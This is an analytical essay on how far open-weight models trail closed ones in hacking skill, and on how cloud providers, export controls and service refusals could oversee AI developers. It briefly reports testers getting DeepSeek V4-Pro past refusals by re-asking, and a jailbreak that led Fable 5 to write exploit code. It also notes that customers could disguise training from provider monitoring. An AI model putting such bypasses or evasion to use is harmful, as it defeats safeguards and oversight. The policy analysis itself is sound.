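*D* is the open model's release date, and *T* is the earliest date on which a closed model reached the same score. On one combined index of tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a score OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. The 3.4-month gap is the time between a closed model and an open model reaching 51, and it does not show when an open model will reach 60.

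Epoch AI's average has the same limitation. Epoch AI found that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. The best open models were also about eight points behind the best closed ones. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain that much between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so open models may be further behind the current frontier than the four-month average suggests.

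*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from work for a technical novice to work for someone with ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. It also tested whether models could carry out long attacks on simulated networks. One such attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

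| Test | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, since January 2026 | Best available | 4 months on average |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI's long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| AISI's long simulated attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | At least 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

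AISI summarises its results as showing that open-weight models lag closed frontier models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2 but understates V4-Pro's lag. V4-Pro did worse on the long attack than a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier for hacking. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no defenders responding to the attack.

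These tests could err in either direction. AISI didn't tune its setup for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the lag, which is almost twice as long on private ones. If that applied to Epoch AI's average, the true lag would be close to eight months.

A sudden advance by closed developers can also leave open ones much further behind than past lags imply. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match those gains. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that later tests by AISI and its American counterpart found K3 better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models.

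### What the lag means for a regulator

A regulator that watched only the leading closed developers might learn of a dangerous ability four to eight months before anyone could download it. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need much longer, about two years, to reach the same ability if it relied only on threefold annual gains in efficiency.

A few months is long enough to warn software companies and fix many of the flaws that a leading model finds, but probably too short to pass a law or replace old hospital equipment. AISI's measurements give no guidance for biology.

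The regulator could also watch the developers that publish weights, which are few and need clusters large enough to find. But a rule based on training compute might miss them. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 each took between 4.2 and 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about half the European threshold. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute.

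The developers' location is a bigger problem. According to Transpacifica, Chinese companies supplied almost all up-to-date open models in mid-2026. American and British regulators can test these models after release but can't order a Chinese company such as Moonshot to delay one. If the Chinese controls take effect, Beijing will have more say than any Western safety agency over which models the world can download.

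After a release, a regulator would have to look for users. The eight-chip server that can hold K3 is equivalent to about 20 H100s. The strictest proposed treaty would monitor anything above 16 H100s, so it would barely cover that server, and current rules on training would not cover it. A server that small would also be easy to hide.

### The arguments for and against release

A closed developer can monitor its users, ban some of them, strengthen its safeguards or withdraw a model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these options permanently. People can also remove the model's safeguards, though they may not need to. K3 helped AISI's testers attack software without refusing. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, but the testers got past this by asking again.

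Low prices add to the danger. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. Repeated attempts could make up for V4-Pro being unreliable, though they would not help with a step it can never complete. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

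Supporters of release can point to AISI, which needs access to weights for some of its safety research. Open weights also let users keep their data on their own machines and rely on a model that nobody else can change or switch off. Because nobody can remotely disable downloaded copies, an open-weight model would have kept working through the export controls that led Anthropic to disable two of its models, but a dangerous one can't be recalled either.

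Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open-weight releases, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face also employs many AI engineers, so its success is weak evidence that a hospital could do the same.

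Open models check incumbents most effectively on price. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost AISI $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. A customer with a cheaper alternative has less reason to accept a leading company's terms. But a model several months behind offers limited protection against someone who uses the best system to seize power. These releases also don't create the conditions for Gan's idealised result, in which every developer shares all its research immediately.

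Developers can make an open-weight model less dangerous before they release it. Tencent and Moonshot weakened their models' hacking skills, while Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in the organisations' systems before it released GLM-5.3. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, thinks removing material on cyberattacks from the training data is cheap and effective but imperfect. Someone with the right data might restore part of the missing skill for a few thousand dollars. Giving defenders several months with a model before its release would be harder to undo, but few companies that compete to release early will want to wait.

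### The concentration that remains

Open weights let many more people use advanced models, but only a few well-funded organisations can train them. If companies such as DeepSeek stopped releasing weights, people could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but those would gradually fall behind newer ones.

Distribution is concentrated too. Hugging Face hosts more than three million models and has over 18 million users. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promises that the site will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia chips to use it. Nvidia has an interest in open models, since everyone who runs one needs chips.

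Nvidia could keep these promises and still gain an advantage. The Indian Express's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) notes a concern that Nvidia could make models on Hugging Face run fastest on its own hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* reports that the US Justice Department has asked how the purchase would affect Nvidia's competitors, and that the deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027.

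Owning Hugging Face would give Nvidia influence over which models people find and which chips they find easiest to use. It would also give governments one large American company to approach if they wanted a model taken down. Nvidia still could not erase a model, because anyone with a copy can host it elsewhere. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Hugging Face is an obvious candidate, though removing a model there would stop casual users more reliably than a determined criminal or a foreign state.

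## How cloud providers could oversee AI developers

Cloud companies could give governments some control over how developers build and run AI models, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their machines from them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud companies much as they already use banks, which check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, and airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse to carry some of them. There are far fewer companies able to host a frontier developer than there are banks, so an AI regulator would have few to supervise.

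The proposal covers anyone who supplies large amounts of compute, including a company that supplies it only to its own researchers. It excludes services that sell access to a finished model. OpenAI would face checks as a customer of Microsoft's cloud, but a ChatGPT user would not.

### Four roles for a provider

| Role | What the provider would do | What it already has | What it can't see or do without inspecting the customer's work |
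|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft | Guards, locks, firewalls and barriers between customers | Tell whether the customer has secured its own software |
| Record keeper | Store records of who used how much compute | Account, billing and hardware records | Tell what the customer was making |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities and what they say about their work | Usage data that could distinguish large-scale training from inference | Tell what data the customer trained on, or whether it ran a safety test |
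| Enforcer | Limit or cut off compute | Physical and software control of the machines | Block one particular model |

Cloud providers already sell security. Heim and colleagues think it is probably good enough against opportunistic thieves if customers also protect themselves, but not against expert attackers with plenty of money and patience. Such attackers are the most likely to target a frontier model. One provider's defences can protect several developers, but a successful attack on the provider could expose them all.

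Record keeping would add little work, since providers need most of the information to bill customers and manage their machines. A regulator could see summary figures on request, while the details would stay confidential unless needed for an investigation. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the records could help investigators find out whose account the agents had used.

Verification takes more effort because the provider has to check a customer's claims. Suppose the law requires developers to notify the government before a very large training run, and one developer says it is only training several small models. The provider could compare that claim with how the developer was using the provider's chips, and report any mismatch to the regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, much like tax audits, for less risky work and continuous monitoring for riskier work.

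A provider could enforce rules by slowing down or stopping a job, or by closing the customer's account. It could also refuse to start a large run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. Heim and colleagues want to keep enforcement separate from verification, because a government may have its own evidence against a customer, and a violation that the provider finds may call for a fine instead of a shutdown. Closing an account is easy, but it stops the customer's harmless work along with the dangerous model.

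### What a very large training run would reveal

Suppose a developer rents chips for a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 40% of an H100's peak speed, the run needs:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

That takes about 116 days with 25,000 chips. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, it would cost $104–208 million, or roughly $27–54 million a month. At 1 to 1.25 kilowatts per chip, the cluster would draw 25–31 megawatts. A provider could not overlook such a customer, because the provider would have to reserve the chips, supply the electricity and collect the payments.

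But the bill shows little about what the customer is doing. A company could run up the same charges by training one very large language model, training ten smaller ones or serving a popular chatbot. Even the number of operations is uncertain. At peak speed, 69 million chip-hours on H100s would allow about 2.5 × 10^26 operations with standard 16-bit numbers, which is above California's threshold. At 15% utilisation, the total would be only 3.7 × 10^25, well below the threshold.

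Technical data would help cloud providers tell training from inference, because chips exchange results far more during training. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use the data they already have to recognise large-scale training and estimate how many operations it took. They admit that customers might disguise their work, and that making the methods hard to fool is an unsolved problem.

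Neither measurement shows whether a model is dangerous. A provider might correctly report a training run of 10^26 operations without knowing whether the model was learning to write poetry or attack computer networks. Heim and colleagues hope that *confidential computing*, which protects data while a machine processes it, could eventually let a customer prove what it had run without revealing its code or data. That would need more research, and someone would still have to decide which facts about a model customers should prove.

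Billing data is also much more useful for finding a new developer than for monitoring a known one. The 25,000 chips in the example would have been only about 2% of what Anthropic was using in December 2025, so their cost would hardly stand out in its bills. Regulators already know who the five frontier developers are, so a check on cloud customers would be most useful for finding a sixth, unless it included technical data about individual jobs.

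### Know-your-customer rules in American law

A know-your-customer rule would require cloud providers to find out who is renting large amounts of compute and why. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Egan and Heim, suggests asking for proof that the customer's company exists, the general purpose of the work, and details of anyone the customer sublets the chips to. Warning signs would include a request for far more compute than leading models normally need, or evidence of training by a customer that had said it would only run finished models.

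The United States has considered several measures of this kind, along with broader controls on chips. Only the last measure in the table is in force.

| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report their training of highly capable models | Revoked |
| Know-your-customer proposal, January 2024 | Turn those duties into detailed regulations | Not final in March 2025 |
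| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Require export licences for advanced chips worldwide | Formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act, passed by the House in January 2026 | Let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips | Not law |
| Draft rule on chip exports, early 2026 | Require some foreign buyers to disclose how they use chips and to accept inspections | Withdrawn in March 2026 |
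| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | Let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse | Introduced in Congress |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Require licences for chips in foreign data centres that supply a lot of compute to Chinese and some other companies | In force since 19 November |

The 2024 proposal began with worries about hacking. An executive order of January 2021 required the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud companies, according to *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the proposal combined that order with parts of the 2023 order on AI.

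A rule proposed by the US Department of Commerce would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign account holder. According to Crowell & Moring, providers would also have had to report transactions that could let a foreigner train a large model useful for cyberattacks, with civil and criminal penalties for those that didn't comply. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, listed the proposal as not enacted in March 2025. By then the government had revoked the 2023 order, one of the proposal's two legal bases.

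Even if the proposal had become law, it would have applied only to foreign customers. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to also record and check domestic customers who use frontier-scale compute. All five frontier developers are American, so checking domestic customers would have mattered more for the safety of frontier models than the proposal.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Export controls came to cover cloud computing separately. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

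In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) banned sending advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't say whether the ban covered renting them out. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies couldn't buy the best chips but seemed free to rent them abroad, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers.

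The House tried to close this gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled technology, according to Latham & Watkins. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the bill still hadn't passed the Senate in mid-November. BIS then issued a rule without waiting for the Senate, and says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

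Anyone who sends advanced chips covered by American export law to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre supplies more than a set amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

BIS measures the compute in *total processing performance*, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800. The threshold is 12 million, or about 760 H100s. At the speed in the earlier example, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies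 export more than twice as much without a licence.

To show that they don't know of a forbidden use, suppliers must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, the US Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that suppliers must also look beyond the direct customer. A company in Singapore that trains a model for a Chinese firm can bring the data centre within the rule.

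If a data centre starts supplying that much compute to a Chinese company years after the chips were sold, it needs BIS's permission for the change of use, even if its current owner took no part in importing them. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that companies must comply while BIS is still taking comments on the rule.

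No licence is needed for a system used only to recommend products or content, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement. This exception doesn't cover systems that generate new text, images or software. The same chips could do either job, so somebody has to check what the customer is running or trust the customer's description.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed more authority. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether existing law allows every part of the rule. BIS also claims its 2023 restrictions already covered some of this renting, for example when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's compute. The National Law Review expects this claim to surprise many companies that thought they were obeying the law.

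The rule is a narrow model for AI safety. It checks whether a customer has links to a restricted country, not whether the customer is developing a dangerous system safely. It also covers hardware sent to foreign countries, so it doesn't appear to apply to chips that stay in the United States. An American developer could train a far larger model in Texas without triggering any of these checks.

### Licence conditions and rules elsewhere

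Export licences could require more direct oversight. A draft American rule from early 2026 would have required foreign buyers of medium-sized clusters to disclose how they used the clusters and let American officials inspect the sites. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, anyone planning to put 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300 chips in one country would probably have had to negotiate with the American government. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March.

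Licence conditions can have little to do with safety. Tom's Hardware says that licences for sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly required those countries to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent at home. BIS could again set conditions under the November rule, because it decides applications under the new control case by case. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

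The European Union already collects some information from data centres for environmental reasons. Heim and colleagues cite a directive that requires sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, data traffic and other statistics. Five hundred kilowatts is enough for about 400 to 500 H100s. A regulator could use these reports to find large sites, but the listed statistics don't include who rents the chips. The EU's duties for powerful models fall on their developers.

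China's proposed export controls of October 2026 also focus on models. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that China, the EU and Britain were all trying to introduce reporting requirements for AI companies or their compute providers. Their plan for oversight by cloud providers depends on countries coordinating such requirements, because developers could otherwise move to wherever the checks were weakest.

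### Developers that own their data centres

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train on their own machines. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 they had about 52% of the compute in use at the five frontier developers. A rule that applied only when one company rented chips from another would therefore miss about half of that compute.

When a company develops AI in its own data centres, Heim and colleagues would treat its data centre division as a provider, even if the company's AI lab is the only customer. The division could measure how much compute the lab used, but its managers and the lab's managers would answer to the same chief executive, so its reports would be little more independent than the lab's own. For these companies, a regulator would need to inspect the records itself or send in an outside auditor.

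The situation is only somewhat better when a cloud company has invested in its customer. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and are two of its main suppliers. If Amazon reported a violation that led a regulator to stop Anthropic's training, Amazon could lose sales and its investment could fall in value.

A provider that competes with its customer could also gain by reporting it too readily or delaying its work during an investigation. Google and SpaceXAI, for example, both rent computing capacity to Anthropic and compete with it. Closer inspection would worsen this conflict of interest, because a provider that could read a customer's code and data to check for danger could also learn how to improve its own models. Heim and colleagues therefore have good reason to start with billing and usage data, even though it reveals less.

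Heim and colleagues acknowledge these relationships and the competition inquiries they have prompted, but leave a full discussion to others. Banks also have to report customers who make them money, and they comply partly because regulators can punish them if they don't. Cloud companies would need a similar reason to report. Penalties like those in the 2024 proposal would help, though they would do little to stop a provider from treating a competitor unfairly.

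### Split accounts and hidden customers

A developer could also divide its work among several providers, and none of them would then know its total compute use. If it spread 69 million chip-hours equally among five providers, each would see about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the Californian threshold. A single training run is hard to divide this way, but a developer could much more easily send experiments to one provider, data generation to another and inference to a third.

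The November rule partly addresses this problem by adding up compute at *linked data centres*, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. A Chinese company might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centres and apparently stay below the threshold at each. That would give it 7,000 chips, enough for many useful experiments. If it connected the data centres for one large training run, they would probably count as linked.

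Resellers create another gap. A data centre may rent chips to a broker, which rents them to a start-up, which trains a model for someone else. Katten recommends that contracts ban resale to restricted companies and give the data centre the right to audit customers and suspend their service. These terms would work better against a careless broker than a dishonest one, because the data centre would still depend on documents the broker supplied.

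Sometimes the provider itself is under suspicion. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes the American investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Officials suspect it of illegally diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China and have visited its sites. If they are right, a regulator that relied on Megaspeed's own records would have been trusting a company that was breaking the law.

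### The cost of checking customers

Smaller cloud companies may find these duties harder to afford because many of the costs don't grow in proportion to sales. A provider needs lawyers and a way to trace company ownership whether it has fifty large customers or five thousand. If the staff and software for customer checks cost each provider $10 million a year, for example, that would be 1% of revenue for a provider with $1 billion in sales but only 0.01% for one with $100 billion.

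Heim and colleagues accept that oversight may affect competition but expect the effect to be limited. Their plan applies to providers large enough to support frontier AI and to customers whose work costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and few small cloud providers have such customers.

The November rule covers smaller rentals. Renting 760 H100s for a year would cost about $10–20 million, and a data centre has to investigate a customer's ownership to know whether the threshold applies. Smaller foreign data centres might turn away complicated customers to avoid the expense, which would send more business to the hyperscalers. A safety rule with a threshold near 10^26 operations would burden small providers much less, but it would miss dangerous models that needed less compute.

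### Reports to a public body

Reporting to a public body would address the problem of developers splitting their computing among providers. If every provider used the same customer identifiers and counted operations in the same way, the body could add up five reports of 2 × 10^25 operations and see that one developer had used 10^26. Heim and colleagues want standard reporting for this reason. Egan and Heim would also let providers share information to catch customers trying to avoid the rules, though competitors would then know more about one another's business.

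A public body could check the providers too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators inspect cloud companies' customer records, usage logs and system settings. It also proposes requiring providers to refuse frontier-scale compute to anyone the authorities haven't approved. The inspections would make Google's reports on its own AI lab, or Amazon's on Anthropic, easier to trust. But the approval requirement would effectively create a licensing system, with the same danger of capture that Howard saw in a licensing board for models.

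Voluntary reporting would be easier to introduce but would leave the conflicts of interest in place. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, under which cloud companies could report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. A company could choose not to report a valuable customer it wanted to keep.

Public reporting would also require countries to agree on who sees the information. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could make it harder for American cloud providers to sell abroad, especially to foreign governments. A European health ministry, for example, might not want its provider to tell the US government how much compute it used. The reports could go first to the customer's own government, with only the largest training runs shared internationally, but this would work only if that government were willing to report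 its own national champion.

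## What past refusals of service show about cloud providers as enforcers

A cloud provider that found a violation would still have to act on it. Cloud companies have cut off customers before, mostly websites that published hateful or dangerous material. The best-known cases are indirect evidence because none involved stopping a frontier training run, but they show what makes a provider act and how easily a customer can find another provider.

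Refusing a developer servers stops it from training anything, whereas a customer shut out of one company's finished model can often switch to another's.

### Websites and a military customer

Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare made the refusals in the table. Cloudflare protects websites from attack. WikiLeaks publishes leaked documents, the Daily Stormer is a neo-Nazi site, and Kiwi Farms is a forum known for organised harassment. 8chan was a message board where suspects in several mass shootings had posted. Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Unit 8200 is part of Israeli military intelligence.

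| Refusal | Stated ground | Speed and notice | What the customer did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and WikiLeaks, December 2010 | It didn't own the documents and might endanger people | About a day after a senator's staff called | Moved to European servers almost at once |
| Cloudflare and the Daily Stormer, August 2017 | It claimed that Cloudflare secretly shared its views | Four days after a deadly far-right rally; no notice | Lost several web addresses, then returned |
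| Cloudflare and 8chan, August 2019 | It had repeatedly failed to deal with violent hatred | A day after a mass shooting; a few hours' notice | Returned under a new name after three months |
| Amazon and Parler, January 2021 | It failed to remove posts encouraging violence | About a day's notice, after weeks of complaints | Returned after five weeks |
| Cloudflare and Kiwi Farms, September 2022 | An immediate threat to human life | Three days after Cloudflare had defended its policy; no notice | Returned within days, with interruptions |
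| Microsoft and Unit 8200, September 2025 | Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians | Seven weeks after a press report | Reportedly moved its data before the cut-off |

Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing secret American diplomatic cables, after being contacted by the staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee. Amazon denied that it had acted because of the government and pointed to its terms of service. No court had ruled that publishing the cables was illegal. If a provider cuts off a customer in response to informal contact from officials, the government does not have to justify an order to a judge.

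Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told his staff that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to throw the Daily Stormer off the internet, and that nobody should have that power. Five years later, Cloudflare defended its reluctance to drop sites such as Kiwi Farms. Three days after that, it blocked the forum, saying that threats had suddenly become much worse. The threats may well have worsened, but a campaign to make Cloudflare drop the site was also at its height.

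8chan stayed offline longest because other suppliers refused it too. It found a new host, but the company that rented servers to that host cut them off. A refusal is much more effective when a supplier further up the supply chain also refuses, and AI has very few such suppliers.

Parler is the only one of the six that took its provider to court. Amazon said it had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. In *Parler v. Amazon Web Services*, Parler argued that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach, and that Amazon had conspired with Twitter, a larger competitor that was also an Amazon customer. Ten days after Parler sued, a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. She found very little evidence of a conspiracy and read the contract as allowing Amazon to cut off a customer immediately for breaking its usage rules. She also rejected the idea that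 the public interest required Amazon to host violent content. Although the ruling was preliminary and Parler dropped the federal case before trial, it suggests that a customer with an ordinary cloud contract has little chance of getting quick help from a court.

Microsoft acted more slowly and explained more. The *Guardian* and its partners reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200 was storing a vast collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft brought in an outside law firm and examined its own business records without reading the customer's files. It found support for parts of the report and switched off some storage and AI services, but continued its other work for the Israeli military.

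This gives some support to the idea that a provider can oversee customers through billing and usage data. But Microsoft already had those records and investigated only after journalists told it what to look for. The delay also gave the customer time to leave. A provider that investigates carefully may have to suspend the customer's work first for its decision to have any effect.

### Refusals by AI developers

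In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned by businesses based in China or other countries it doesn't serve, even if those companies operated elsewhere. The rule took effect immediately. Anthropic said such owners could be legally forced to share data with their governments, and that their subsidiaries might use Claude to help build competing models.

Anthropic therefore based the ban on both security and commercial grounds. According to the *Financial Times*, an Anthropic executive expected it to cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, so Anthropic wasn't simply trying to increase sales, though keeping Claude away from competitors could be worth more than the lost revenue. Customers had little basis for an appeal because Anthropic judged them by their ownership rather than their conduct. Z.ai quickly offered to help Claude's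 customers switch to its own models. The ban probably didn't keep out the most determined users, since Anthropic later accused MiniMax of copying Claude on a large scale.

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, a popular tool for writing software with AI, began when SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026. OpenAI's contract let it cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms. It cited Twitter's breach of an earlier contract after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access on 12 November, about eleven weeks later, the longest notice the contract allowed.

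OpenAI mentioned safety, but it had a commercial reason too. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that the decision would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by opening their own OpenAI accounts, so many would mainly have lost convenience.

The cut-off never happened. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived and that the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. Under the agreement, Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would get OpenAI's most capable models as well. The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models, but neither company has published those protections. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guesses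 that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock-market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent it data centres. Nobody has confirmed either guess. An outsider can't tell whether the new terms solved a real problem or whether OpenAI used the threat to get a better deal.

### The order against Anthropic's newest models

A government can also order a developer to cut off users. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign-national employees. The order didn't give details of the security concern behind it.

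The order used export controls. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, cites an Axios report that Anthropic would need a licence even to transfer the models within the United States. The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality while people were using the models, so it switched them off for everybody, including Americans. Identity checks would have allowed a narrower response, but Anthropic says it had deployed a model to hundreds of millions of people, and it would have had to ask all of them for proof of nationality.

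The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers. They had found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. This is some evidence against the fear that a cloud company will always protect a customer it has invested in. But Amazon also sells its own AI models, and the published accounts don't show that it wanted the government to go so far.

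Anthropic disputed the danger in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), saying that weaker models, including one with open weights, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government hasn't published its evidence. But if the tests are right, the order removed a capability that attackers could easily get elsewhere.

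The government eased the controls on 26 June, letting a set of American organisations use Mythos 5, and lifted them for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with a new filter. The company says the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

Anthropic got the models back by negotiating rather than appealing. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models. The government had ordered the suspension over one jailbreak, but the agreement also gave it some influence over models that didn't exist yet.

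There was also reason to suspect a political motive. NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* reports that in March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let Claude power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A Business Standard commentary said the June order may have been partly strong-arming. But *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, so officials were apparently worried about more than one company. Without published reasons, nobody outside the government could judge how much each motive mattered.

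### Whether a training run could move like a website

WikiLeaks could move almost at once because a website needs only a few servers, and hundreds of companies rent those. Copying a half-trained model would not take long either. Training software typically stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, so a model of Kimi K3's size would take up:

2.8 trillion × 16 bytes ≈ 45 terabytes

A 100-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer that in about an hour. But the developer would have difficulty finding somewhere to continue, because a run of 10^26 operations, as in the earlier example, needed a cluster of 25,000 chips for 116 days.

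Large clusters sometimes become available quickly. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to give Anthropic access to all of Colossus 1 within a month, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). But SpaceX had that much spare capacity for a particular reason. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. If SpaceX struggled to connect its own sites, a developer that had just lost its provider would find it hard to assemble a cluster from leftover chips at several companies. The developer would also have to adapt its training software if it moved from Nvidia's chips to Google's or Amazon's.

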